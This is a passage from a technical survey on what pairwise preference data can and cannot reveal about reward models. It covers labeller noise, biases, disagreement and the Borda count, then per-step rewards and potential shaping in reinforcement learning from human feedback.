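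Kallus proves a similar result for language models. Suppose two score functions fit the same choice rates, each with its own curve. The gaps in one must then be some increasing function $m$ of the gaps in the other. If three answers to a prompt have gaps $u$ and $v$ between neighbours, the outer gap is $u + v$, so

$$m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v)$$

The only increasing functions with this property for all $u$ and $v$ are multiples, $m(u) = au$. Cubing turns gaps of 1, 1 and 2 into 1, 1 and 8, so the first two no longer sum to the third. The proof requires the data to contain triples of answers with every combination of gap sizes (at least when $v$ is small), and comparisons of all three pairs in each triple. A dataset with two answers per prompt contains no triples, so it can't meet this requirement.

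A finite dataset doesn't give a complete scale for measuring gaps either, but it can still show which of two gaps is larger. If A beats B more often than B beats C, the gap between A and B is larger than the gap between B and C under every curve in the table. B's score is then below the midpoint between A and C, so an even gamble between A and C beats B. We can settle the original example by assuming only that the same increasing curve applies to all the pairs and that we should evaluate a gamble by averaging these scores.

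### The unit of the scale is the labeller's noise

None of this determines the scale. To see why, add a number $\beta$ for how consistent the labeller is:

$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[r(A) - r(B)]\big)$$

Choices determine only the product of the labeller's consistency, $\beta$, and the reward gap. A gap of 2 with $\beta = 1$ gives a choice rate of 88.1%, and so does a gap of 1 with $\beta = 2$. The Bradley–Terry model in its usual form sets $\beta$ to 1, so its gaps are in units of the labeller's noise. If a developer replaces the labellers with more consistent ones who have the same opinions, the fitted gaps grow even though the answers are no further apart in quality.

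The unit matters in training. Doubling all the rewards changes the aim from the first section into

$$\mathbb{E}[2r] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL} = 2\Big(\mathbb{E}[r] - \tfrac{\tau}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}\Big)$$

which has the same solution as halving the penalty. More careful labellers would therefore let the model drift further from its starting point unless the developer also raised $\tau$. Kallus avoids the problem by fixing how far the model may drift instead of the strength of the penalty. The scale of the rewards then makes no difference to the best model.

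Comparisons from several labellers reveal how consistent the labellers are relative to each other. If two labellers share the same scores and pick A over B 88.1% and 73.1% of the time, the first is twice as consistent as the second. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each labeller a "trust" value that plays the role of $\beta$ and is negative for a labeller who systematically picks the worse option. Allowing negative values creates a new ambiguity, because reversing the sign of every trust value and every score leaves the product of trust and score unchanged. The same comparisons could then come from labellers who favour the better option or from labellers who favour the worse option under the opposite ranking, so they don't reveal even the order without an assumption about the labellers. Hosseini and colleagues assume that most labellers are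 reliable, and in simulations where this was true, their method found the right orientation about 99% of the time.

If consistency, $\beta$, can vary from pair to pair, comparisons reveal only the order of the scores, not the size of the gaps. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves this by solving for $\beta$ separately for each pair. Suppose A beats B and B beats C 73.1% of the time, and A beats C 88.1% of the time. Then $\beta$ times the score gap must be 1, 1 and 2 for the three pairs. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 fit if $\beta$ is 1 throughout. Scores of 3, 1 and 0 also fit if $\beta$ is 1/2 for the first pair, 1 for the second and 2/3 for the third. Any scores in the same order can fit this way. The paper also allows each pair a default, a pull towards one option that is unrelated to its score. Any scores can then fit, including those in the wrong order. A larger network or more data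 of the same kind would not resolve the ambiguity.

Letting every pair have its own consistency is an extreme assumption, and a theory that can explain any set of choices doesn't predict much. But the misspelling example shows that consistency does vary somewhat between pairs. Two long proofs, for instance, are harder to compare than two jokes, so labellers may choose between the proofs less consistently even if the proofs differ more in quality. A model with a fixed $\beta$ would then understate the gap between the proofs.

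A milder version lets consistency vary only between prompts. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows that comparisons still can't separate a prompt's noise level from the score gaps between its answers, unless each comparison includes a known margin, a handicap of fixed size, and no set of scores could produce those margins as differences. Margins of 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 1 for A over C meet this condition, because the first two would require A to score 2 more than C. If the last margin were 2, the condition would fail, because scores of 2, 1 and 0 would produce all three margins.

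### When each answer has its own noise

Some reward models estimate a separate amount of noise for each answer, so that they can represent an answer that divides opinion. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study a version in which a labeller's impression of answer $y$ follows a bell curve with mean $r(y)$ and standard deviation $s(y)$. The probability of choosing $y_1$ over $y_2$ is then

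$$\Phi\left(\frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\sqrt{s(y_1)^2 + s(y_2)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal curve. This is Thurstone's model with unequal fluctuations.

The Bradley–Terry model can represent a split vote only as a small gap. If 55% of labellers prefer one answer, the gap must be 0.2. In the more flexible model, the same 55% could come from two similar answers with little noise or two very different answers with a lot of noise. Fang and colleagues prove that it is impossible to tell from comparisons which of these explanations is correct. Multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive number $c$ multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by $c$, so the probability doesn't change. For example, means of 2 and 0 with standard deviations of 1 give a choice rate of 92.1%, and so do means of 20 and 0 with standard deviations of 10.

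When judges compare answers only within prompts, $c$ can differ from prompt to prompt, just as the prompt offset can. We could multiply the means and standard deviations for one prompt by 10, and leave the other prompts alone, without changing any predicted choice rate. An unusually large standard deviation therefore doesn't show that a prompt is controversial. The choice rate also depends on the sum $s(y_1)^2 + s(y_2)^2$, so if each answer appears in only one comparison, we can't tell which of the two is noisier. Fang and colleagues remove the ambiguity by adding judgements of single answers against two fixed thresholds, which a later section examines.

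Psychologists encountered the same problem long before reward models existed. *Generalized Thurstone Models for Ranking* (Yellott, 1980) builds on earlier work that established when different versions of Thurstone's theory cannot be distinguished using people's choices. Tsai writes in *Remarks on the identifiability of Thurstonian paired comparison models under multiple judgment* that it is well known that several versions of the model can represent the same data.

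### Differences or ratios?

Even when the link function is known and the fit is perfect, comparisons cannot show whether a score or its exponential measures how good an answer is. The Bradley–Terry model can be written with scores, whose differences determine the choice probabilities, or with Bradley's strengths, which are the exponentials of those scores and whose ratios determine the probabilities. The two forms give identical probabilities for every pair, so no comparison could favour one over the other.

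The choice between scores and strengths matters once we take averages. Suppose A beats B 73.1% of the time, and B beats C equally often. Their scores are 2, 1 and 0, so if we average scores, B is exactly as good as an even gamble between A and C. Their strengths are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so if we average strengths, the gamble is worth 4.19 and is better than B. Debreu's conditions hold in both cases. They guarantee a scale on which choice rates depend on differences, but not that this is the right scale for averaging.

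The two readings also differ in what the comparisons leave undetermined. If scores measure value, it is an additive constant. Adding a constant to every score multiplies every strength by a positive number, so if strengths measure value, it is the unit. Zero then has a definite meaning, because an answer of strength zero would never win against an answer of positive strength. This zero point comes entirely from the decision to treat strengths as value, and the choices are no evidence for that decision.

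*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) gives three objections to relying on noise. First, earlier work showed that comparisons can be enough to find the best model if choices depend on differences in utility, but the paper proves that this guarantee fails if they depend on ratios, as a later section discusses. Second, it isn't clear when noise tracks the strength of a preference at all. Third, even if it does, we would have to know the relationship in advance.

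Zhao and colleagues also call these noise models mostly unverifiable. That is too strong for the form of the curve, because the three-outcome test can refute an assumed form, and a rich enough dataset lets us estimate the curve instead of assuming it. The criticism is fair for the choice between differences and ratios, which we would need a different kind of question to settle, such as whether the labeller would take a 50-50 gamble between A and C over B.

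### Most pairs have only one label

So far we have assumed that we can observe choice rates. The 303 students in Vienna all judged the same few pairs, so each pair had a rate. In a typical reward-model dataset, each pair has a single label, which gives a rate of either 0% or 100%.

A reward model computes its scores from the text, so it can in effect estimate a rate by pooling pairs that it treats as similar. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs in which one answer cites a source and the other doesn't, and labellers picked the answer with the source in 731 of them. A network that detects no other relevant difference will learn a reward gap of 1 for citing a source, although nobody judged any pair twice.

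Pooling pairs reveals the size of a reward gap only if the pairs are alike. For example, labellers might prefer the answer with a source 96.2% of the time for medical questions and 50% of the time for poem requests. If each kind makes up half the prompts, the overall rate is again 73.1%. The true gaps are 3.2 for medical questions and 0 for poems, but a network that fails to distinguish them learns a gap of 1 for both. That is less than the average true gap of 1.6, because the logistic curve flattens at high rates. A better network would separate the two kinds of prompt, so the fitted size of a preference depends on which prompts the network can distinguish as well as on the labellers' choices.

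Some datasets do have several labels per pair. In their work on noise, Fang and colleagues list MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM, in which a substantial share of the pairs received split votes. But they add that standard training reduces the votes to a single majority label. If the true gap is 1 and three labellers each pick A independently with a probability of 73.1%, the majority picks A 82.2% of the time, which looks like a gap of 1.5. A true gap of 2 looks like 3.2. Majority voting thus exaggerates all gaps, and large ones by a slightly larger factor. Training on the share of votes for each answer, as Fang and colleagues do, avoids this distortion.

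## What does a fitted score mean when labellers are biased or disagree?

The results so far assume that judges choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, or at least that their choice probabilities depend only on differences in scores. Fitting software doesn't check this assumption, and it produces scores from almost any set of comparisons, even those that no scores could explain.

### The closest fit

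Pukdee and colleagues start from the data instead of the model. For each pair of answers that judges compare, unlimited data reveal only how often they choose one over the other. Minimizing the usual training loss then gives the scores whose predicted choice rates are closest to the real ones, as measured by the KL divergence between the two rates, averaged over pairs, with more weight on pairs that judges compare more often. If some set of scores reproduces every rate, the fitted scores do too; otherwise, they are a compromise between errors on different pairs.

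Suppose three equally large groups rank answers A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Every person is consistent, yet A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each time by two-thirds to one-third. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses these rates to show why no scores fit. Each rate implies a score gap of 0.69, so the gaps around the loop would add up to 2.08. But the gaps between three scores always add up to zero around a loop, because the loop ends at the score where it started.

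If judges compare the three pairs equally often, the closest fit gives all three answers the same score. If they compare C with A only a tenth as often as the other pairs, the closest fit puts A 0.52 above B and B 0.52 above C. It then predicts that A beats C 74% of the time, although two-thirds of people prefer C. People's preferences are the same in both cases, so the scores differ only because the developer changed how often each pair was compared.

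Pukdee and colleagues tested the theory on simulated data. They altered a set of Bradley–Terry choice rates so that no scores could reproduce them, but kept the closest-fitting scores the same. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores approached the same target in both cases. The predicted choice rates were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the original data and 6.6 points for the altered data. Scores can therefore converge as the data grow while the choice rates they imply stay wrong.

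Pukdee and colleagues also point out that the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly if a developer draws each winner from one source and each loser from another, independently. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the ratio between its frequency among winners and its frequency among losers. An answer that makes up 4% of winners and 1% of losers would score 1.39. Some developers do build datasets from a "good" generator and a "bad" one, and a perfect fit is then evidence about the two generators, not about human judgement. They warn that the model may fit badly when a developer produces each winner by editing the loser, since the two are then far from independent.

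A reward model may also obscure conflicting preferences by treating different answers as the same. Dong and colleagues separate the error from this merging from the error that remains because no single score can reproduce the preference rates. A more detailed representation reduces the first error but can increase the second, since it separates answers whose preferences form a cycle. On datasets of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, they often found the lowest total error at an intermediate level of detail. Extra detail can't worsen the best possible fit, because a score can ignore it, so the result probably reflects limits on the scores or imperfect training.

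### Getting only the order right

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only order consistency, not accurate choice probabilities. Order consistency means that whenever one answer is truly better than another, it gets the higher score. Any increasing transformation of the true reward meets this requirement. As the coding agent example showed, the order is enough to pick the best of several answers, but not to choose between a gamble and a certain outcome.

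The weaker aim allows simpler methods. Sun and colleagues train an ordinary classifier to predict from a single answer whether it won or lost its comparison, then use the classifier's output as the score. Adding a constant to every score changes the classifier's loss, unlike the Bradley–Terry loss. But each comparison supplies one winner and one loser, so the level of an answer's score depends on the answers it was compared with. Even if all the answers to a prompt are terrible, they still win half their comparisons on average.

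Order consistency also needs an assumption about the judges. Sun and colleagues assume that a judge picks the better answer at least half the time, and more often when the gap between the answers is larger. Under this assumption, they prove that a model that agrees with the labels must mostly agree with the true order. The guarantee is loose. If the model matches 99.75% of the labels, and the labels are at least 97.3% reliable on nine pairs out of ten, the model is guaranteed to order only 65% of pairs correctly. The assumption matters more than these numbers because it rules out any judge who reliably prefers the worse answer.

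### Correct majorities, wrong ranking

Even if most people get every pair right, the fitted ranking can be wrong. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* gives an example with three answers whose true values are 2, 1 and 0. Judges find some pairs harder to evaluate than others, so the log-odds of a correct choice, $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$, don't match the gaps in value. With one version of the paper's numbers, the rates are:

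| Pair | True gap | Log-odds | Better answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 0.4 | 59.9% |
| A against C | 2 | 0.4 | 59.9% |
| B against C | 1 | 2.0 | 88.1% |

For example, judges might compare a long technical explanation (A), a plain one (B), and a plain one with an obvious mistake (C). The mistake is easy to see when C is compared with B, but judges comparing C with A have to work through two very different texts and often guess. If judges compare all pairs equally often, the best-fitting scores are 1.11 for B, 0.98 for A and 0 for C. B scores highest because it beats C so often, even though most judges correctly prefer A to B.

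The paper gives an exact test for whether any scores could fit. For each loop of compared answers, the test sums the log-odds that each answer beats the next. If the comparisons link all the answers, a single set of scores fits if and only if the sum is zero for every loop. Here, the loop from A to B to C and back to A gives 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0, so no scores fit. A dataset with two answers per prompt has no loops, so it passes automatically.

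*Attention Limited Reward Learning* applied this idea to votes from Chatbot Arena. After dropping ties and rarely compared pairs, it used 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. Loops that failed to cancel accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log-odds. If one score per model explained everything, chance would produce 2.5% on average and more than 3.5% only one time in twenty. So a single score doesn't quite fit, but using one loses only about 0.003 bits per comparison, and much of that is sampling noise. When ties were counted as half a win for each side, the result was no longer significant at the 5% level. The votes also pool many people and prompts, so disagreement could explain the loops as well as limited attention could.

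### A taste for short answers

A bias that passes the loop test is harder to deal with. Suppose judges have a steady taste for concise answers, or for a familiar format, that has nothing to do with what the developer wants to measure. Give each answer $i$ a true value $v_i$ and a bonus $b_i$ for its style. If judges respond to the sum, the log-odds that $i$ beats $j$ are

$$(v_i + b_i) - (v_j + b_j)$$

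Suppose labellers score each answer $i$ by its value $v_i$ plus a bias $b_i$, and the log-odds that they prefer one answer to another equal the difference between the two scores. These log-odds sum to zero around any loop of comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly, and the fitted score is $v_i + b_i$, up to a constant. For example, if three answers have values of 2, 1 and 0, and the last gets a bonus of 3 for being short, the fitted scores are 2, 1 and 3, and the worst answer ranks first. Unbiased labellers who considered the short answer the best, with values of 2, 1 and 3, would make the same choices with exactly the same probabilities.

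We can split each fitted score into value and bias however we like without changing the fit. Even perfect accuracy on held-out comparisons wouldn't show which split is right, because the same judges, with the same biases, labelled those too.

Some biases are easier to remove because they depend on how the answers are presented rather than on the answers themselves. For example, judges may favour whichever answer they see first, and a developer can measure this by showing the same pair in both orders. If A wins 88.1% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, the log-odds are 2 and 0. A's score is then 1 higher than B's, and coming first adds 1 to an answer's log-odds of winning. This method doesn't work for a bias towards conciseness, because changing an answer's length changes the answer.

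Developers can estimate how scores vary with length and subtract the effect. But a longer answer may win because it is padded or because it explains more, and subtracting the whole effect treats both as bias. Whether that is right depends on what the developer wanted to measure, which the comparisons contain no information about. A separate check of the answers, such as whether their facts are correct, might help.

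### When people want different things

Pooling causes trouble even if every labeller is unbiased. Suppose 60% of people gain 3 from answer A relative to B, and the other 40% gain 10 from B relative to A. Each person chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model with their own scores. The pooled choice rate for A is

$$0.6\,\sigma(3) + 0.4\,\sigma(-10) \approx 57\%$$

and the fitted gap is +0.29 in favour of A. But the mean gain from A is $0.6 \times 3 - 0.4 \times 10 = -2.2$. A model trained on the fitted scores would learn to give answer A, which is worse on average.

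The strength of the smaller group's preference barely affects the pooled choice rate because its members already choose B almost every time. If they gained 100 from B instead of 10, the mean gain from A would fall to −38.2, but the pooled rate of choosing A would fall by less than 0.002 percentage points.

More comparisons can't fix this, because a population in which everyone gains 0.29 from A would produce the same choice rate, and in that population A is better on average. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that, for people who never err, no method can always recover the order of the mean utilities from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to any continuous choice curve, including the logistic one.

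Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the labels but isn't given to the reward model, such as the labeller's identity or instructions. In the public dataset HH-RLHF, some labellers chose the more helpful answer and others chose the more harmless one, but a reward model trained on both sets gets only the prompts, answers and choices. Their method estimates a distribution of scores for each answer. Differences between answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the combined data. This drop indicated hidden context, even though the method had no data on which criterion each labeller used.

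### The Borda count

What does the fitted score measure in a mixed population, if not the mean? Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it ranks answers by their Borda count, which here means an answer's average chance of beating the other answers. The proof is short. At the best fit, nudging one score up or down can't improve the likelihood, and setting that derivative to zero gives

$$\sum_{j \neq i} P(i \text{ chosen over } j) = \sum_{j \neq i} \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

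The left side sums answer $i$'s real win rates over its opponents, and the right side sums the win rates that the fitted scores predict. Of any two answers, the one with the higher score has the larger sum on the right, so it must also have the larger sum on the left.

The result assumes that judges compare every pair equally often and that the reward model can give each answer any score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that the second condition fails for a reward model that computes each score as a weighted sum of features. A large neural network comes closer to meeting it.

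A Borda count uses each person's ranking but not the strength of their preferences. If a person never errs, their contribution to an answer's score is the share of other answers they rank below it. Their favourite therefore counts the same whether they prefer it strongly or only slightly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot, most of whose users come from high-income families and prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on the users' choices would remove information that matters enormously to a few people, for a small gain to the others.

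The fitted scores do rank answers by their mean value if people's deviations from the mean are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. The grant example breaks this condition because opinions about the grant vary far more than opinions about the other answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues ran a simulation with options numbered from 0 to 1. Up to 0.8, everyone valued an option at its number. Above 0.8, half the population valued it at twice its number and half at zero, so the mean was still its number. Option 1 had the highest mean, but the fitted scores closely followed the Borda count, which is highest just below 0.8.

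Ignoring intensity isn't always a fault, because catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a different kind of counterexample, in which two people prefer red to green to blue and three prefer blue to red to green. Red collects 7 wins, blue 6 and green 2, so the Borda count ranks red first although most people's favourite is blue. The paper describes this result as counterintuitive. But red is nobody's last choice, and it also has the highest average benefit if the steps between ranks are worth the same to everyone. The example is therefore a good objection to the Borda count only if the aim is majority rule rather than average benefit.

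The three who like blue can also make it win by lying. If they claim to prefer green to red, red drops to 4 wins, green rises to 5, and blue wins with 6. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that labellers who want to influence a model have an incentive to lie in this way.

### The other answers matter

An answer's Borda count depends on how often each alternative appears in the dataset. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of people and three answers. One type scores the answers 6, 1 and 4, and the other 3, 9 and 4, so the second answer has the highest mean score. If the third answer makes up 2% of the alternatives and the other two share the rest equally, training on unlimited comparisons ranks the second answer above the first. If the third answer makes up 4%, the order of the first two flips, even though the third isn't the best in either case and nobody's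 opinion of the first two has changed.

To see how often this could happen, they estimated scores from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Changing how often each option appears could alter the ranking for 20% of the questions and the winner for 9%. The scores came from a model of the survey responses, and the calculation looked for any change in how often options appear that would alter the ranking or winner, so the 20% is not an estimate of how many real reward models have the wrong order.

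Near-duplicate answers cause a worse failure when labellers choose from longer lists. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) considers queries with one concise answer from GPT-3.5 and three more informative ones from GPT-4. Suppose 70% of people prefer the informative style and pick among those three at random. Labellers then choose each informative answer about 23% of the time and the concise one 30% of the time, so a standard reward model gives the concise style a higher score. The problem is much milder when labellers see only two answers at a time, which is an argument for pairwise comparisons.

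### A defence of current practice

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that RLHF works well despite breaking many rules of good voting because developers usually pay for only one label per pair. If exactly one person compares each pair of answers to a prompt, every observed win rate is 0 or 1, and an answer's Borda count is the number of other answers it beat. An answer that beat all the others must therefore come first. If the labels form a complete ranking without loops, the fit reproduces that ranking.

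This is correct, but the "majority" for each pair is one person. In the earlier case, a single labeller chooses A 57% of the time and B 43%, and the theorem guarantees only that the fitted scores will agree with whatever that labeller chose, not that the choice represents the population. A network also pools similar pairs from different prompts, so it can still learn something close to the population's rates, in which case the Borda result applies again.

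Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majority rule "largely incidental", a result of tight budgets. For datasets with several labels per pair, they suggest training on the majority's choice alone. The fit then ranks answers by how many other answers they beat in a majority vote, a method known as the Copeland rule. In the colour example, blue would win. The majority prefers A to B, so the method would still pick the answer with the lower mean and would also exaggerate its lead.

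### Finding groups in anonymous data

If we don't know who gave which label, we can't discover the 60% and the 40% from comparisons of only two answers, because one choice rate can't determine both groups' gaps and their relative size. More answers help. With four answers and two groups, there are seven unknowns (three gaps for each group and the groups' relative size) but only six pairs. With five answers, there are nine unknowns and ten pairs.

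Fang and colleagues report in their survey that a mixture of two Bradley–Terry models is generically identifiable with five or more items. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) defines "generically" to mean that the exceptions take up zero volume in the space of possible scores. One exception is a population whose two groups have the same scores, because the size of each group then can't be worked out from the choice rates.

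The impossibility results still hold, because they concern methods that must work for every population. The mixture result assumes that there are exactly two groups, that each follows the Bradley–Terry model, and that we know the choice rates precisely. A prompt with two answers and one label falls far short of these conditions. To tell whether the smaller group gains 10 or 20 from B by looking at that pair alone, we would also have to detect a change of 0.002 percentage points in the pooled rate, which would take billions of comparisons. Intermediate answers would make this easier because we could measure a large gap in smaller steps.

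### Knowing who chose what

Recording which labels came from the same person is much more practical. Suppose each person judges A against B twice, independently. In the divided population, 54% of people would pick A both times. If everyone gained 0.29 from A, only 33% would. A few dozen people would probably be enough to tell these populations apart, although one label per person would never be enough. People may remember their first answer and repeat it, so it is better to ask about different pairs and look for patterns in each person's answers.

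Shirali and colleagues use pairs of labels in this way to estimate how much people's gaps vary, then correct the training loss for the variation. The correction is an approximation that works when people differ moderately. For gaps as far apart as +3 and −10, it would give A a probability of 1.56, which is impossible because probabilities can't exceed 1.

An exact method exists if a representative of every type labels every pair. Consider a panel of five, with three people from the larger group and two from the smaller. The chance of a unanimous vote for A is the product of the five chances of choosing A, and similarly for B. Dividing one by the other gives

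$$\frac{P(\text{all choose A})}{P(\text{all choose B})} = e^{3 + 3 + 3 - 10 - 10} = e^{-11}$$

The exponent is five times the mean gain of −2.2, so unanimous votes reveal the mean, but such a panel would be unanimous only about once in 9,400 votes. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any method that trains the language model directly on panel votes must discard the split votes to reliably find the best model.

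One experiment tested the idea on HH-RLHF with three simulated types of people, who liked long, short and medium-length texts. A reward model trained on anonymous labels agreed with the mean reward on 89.6% of test pairs, and one trained on unanimous labels agreed on 93.9%. The experiment repeated each vote until the types agreed, which would be expensive with real people.

An alternative is to train a separate reward model for each type of person and average the scores, which uses every label. But this needs many comparisons from each type, and *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) notes that a platform with plenty of comparisons overall may still struggle to get repeated ones from any single user.

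### Whose unit?

Even a complete record of everyone's choices leaves each person's scores with an unknown additive constant and an unknown scale. The constants don't matter if we average the scores, because adding 10 to all of one person's scores raises every answer's mean by the same amount. Shirali and colleagues give this as one reason for averaging. Other rules don't have this advantage. If we wanted to maximise the score of the worst-off person, for example, who counted as worst-off would depend on the arbitrary constants.

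The gains of 3 and 10 can't be averaged directly because each is measured in units of that group's own noise. Choices reveal only a person's consistency multiplied by the gap in reward between the answers. If the smaller group is six times as consistent as the larger one, its gain from B is 1.7 instead of 10 in the larger group's units, and the mean gain from A is +1.1 instead of −2.2. A is then the better answer, even though every person would make the same choices with the same probabilities.

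A sixfold difference is plausible. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The steepness of their choice curves varied by a factor of six, although everyone faced the same gaps. We can correct for this because the experimenters set the angles, so we know the true gaps. We can't make the same correction when comparing two people's enjoyment of a poem, because nobody knows the true gap.

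Asking labellers to choose between gambles would show how large the gaps between one person's scores are relative to each other, but not how they compare with anyone else's. A developer could rescale everyone's scores to run from 0 to 1, but this assumes that the difference between the best and worst answers matters equally to everyone. With only two answers, each person's preferred answer scores 1 and the other scores 0, so choosing the answer with the higher mean is again a majority vote.

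*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes using the time people take to choose. It assumes that a person gathers evidence until it reaches some threshold, and that stronger preferences make evidence build up faster. The method estimates the threshold and the population's average speed from anonymous choices and response times. Response times do contain information that the choices lack. In the experiment with tilted bars, people took 2.2 seconds on average when the options were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. But to treat the average speed as average benefit, we have to assume that equal speeds mean equal benefits for different people, and some people may choose faster only because they read faster.

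## Which rewards fit the same comparisons when outcomes are sequences of actions?

So far, each outcome has had a single score. But a robot crossing a room takes many actions, and training usually works better with a reward for each one. Labellers compare stretches of behaviour, and the learning algorithm has to infer a reward for each action from those comparisons. Many different per-action rewards can fit the same comparisons, and some would train an agent to do the opposite of what the labellers wanted.

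### Rewards that arrive step by step

A state describes the situation at one moment, such as a van's position on a map. The agent takes an action, such as driving one square north, and ends up in a new state, sometimes with an element of chance. The reward function gives a number $R(s,a,s')$ to the step from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$. The return of a sequence is its total reward:

$$G = R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots$$

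A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. If $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 counts as 9 when it arrives one step later and 8.1 when it arrives two steps later. If $\gamma = 1$, there is no discounting. Some tasks end, for example when the van reaches its destination, and others go on indefinitely. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return from every state.

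Christiano and colleagues scored each clip by its summed reward. Later papers call this sum the clip's partial return, because a clip usually covers only part of a task.

### A constant on every step

Suppose the van has to reach a depot. Each step on smooth road has a reward of −1, and each step on rough road has a reward of −3. Labellers compare two-step clips. A clip of two smooth steps has a return of −2, and a clip with one smooth and one rough step has a return of −4, so labellers prefer the first 88.1% of the time.

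Adding 2 to the reward for every step makes smooth steps worth 1 and rough steps −1. The two clips then have returns of 2 and 0, and labellers still prefer the first 88.1% of the time. In general, adding $c$ to every step raises the return of a clip of $L$ steps by $cL$. If the two clips in each pair are equally long, the difference between their returns doesn't change. With discounting, the increase is smaller but still the same for both clips.

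The two rewards lead to different behaviour. Under the first, the van should take the route to the depot with the smallest total penalty. Under the second, it gets 1 for every step on smooth road and nothing after it arrives, so a van trained to maximise its total reward would drive around for ever. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the simplest case, in which a task with a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal produces the same comparisons as one with a reward of +1 per step. The added constant matters because the agent's choices determine how long the task lasts. If every route took the same number of steps, the constant would not change which route was best.

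Shifting the learned rewards to an average of zero, as Christiano and colleagues did, doesn't solve this problem. If half the steps in the van's data are smooth and half are rough, the average reward is −2, and the shift produces exactly the reward that keeps the van driving. Knox and colleagues point out that researchers, including Christiano's team, often force every task to run for a fixed number of steps. This makes the constant harmless, which Knox and colleagues suspect is part of the reason for the practice.

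### Potential shaping

Adding a constant is related to a larger family of changes called potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999. We choose a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, for each state, and change the reward for each step to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent receives a state's potential (discounted) when it arrives and pays it back when it leaves. Over a sequence of $n$ steps, everything in the middle cancels:

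$$G' = G + \gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

In an endless task with discounting, $\gamma^n$ shrinks to zero, so the complete return changes by $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return from a given start therefore changes by the same amount, and the optimal policies stay the same.

For example, a robot walks through a doorway and then to a goal, with a reward of 0 for the first step and 10 for the second. If $\gamma = 0.9$, its return is 9. If we give the doorway a potential of 10 and every other state 0, the reward becomes 9 for the first step and 0 for the second. The return is still 9, but the robot now gets its reward for reaching the doorway.

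Giving every state the same potential $k$ adds the same constant, $\gamma k - k = -(1-\gamma)k$, to the reward at every step. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and $k = -20$, the constant is 2. In an endless task, this raises every complete return by 20, so comparisons between complete returns don't change.

In a task that can end, the potential has to be zero in the final state, where the agent collects no further reward. If the potential is −20 everywhere else, shaping adds 2 to the reward for each ordinary step and 20 to the reward for the last step. That 20 equals what the agent would have gained by continuing forever, so shaping gives no advantage to delay. Adding 2 to every step, including the last, is not potential shaping because it leaves out the larger final reward. It would give an extra 5.42 to a van that finishes in three steps and an extra 20 to one that never finishes.

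### What each kind of comparison leaves open

Skalse and colleagues classify such cases by which changes to the reward function leave the data the same, and which leave the result of using the reward function the same. The data are good enough for a purpose if every change that leaves the data the same also leaves the result the same. Comparisons of equal-length clips are not good enough for finding the van's best policy, because adding 2 to the reward at every step changes that policy but not the data. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) takes the same approach to tasks with several objectives.

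The table gives results for five kinds of comparison. Clips can have any length and start anywhere. A whole trajectory begins in one of the task's starting states and is infinitely long; if the task ends, the remaining steps have zero reward. "Noisy" means labellers choose according to the Bradley–Terry model with a known level of consistency.

| Comparisons | Changes that leave the data the same | Enough to find an optimal policy? |
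|---|---|---|
| Noisy, clips | Rewards for impossible steps | Yes |
| Noisy, whole trajectories | Potential shaping with equal potentials at all starts; rewards for unreachable steps | Yes |
| Noiseless, clips | Rewards for impossible steps; positive scaling, and in some tasks any change that preserves zero and the order of the rewards | Not always |
| Noiseless, whole trajectories | Everything in the second row, positive scaling, and sometimes more | Not always |
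| Gambles over whole trajectories | Everything in the second row, and positive scaling | Yes |

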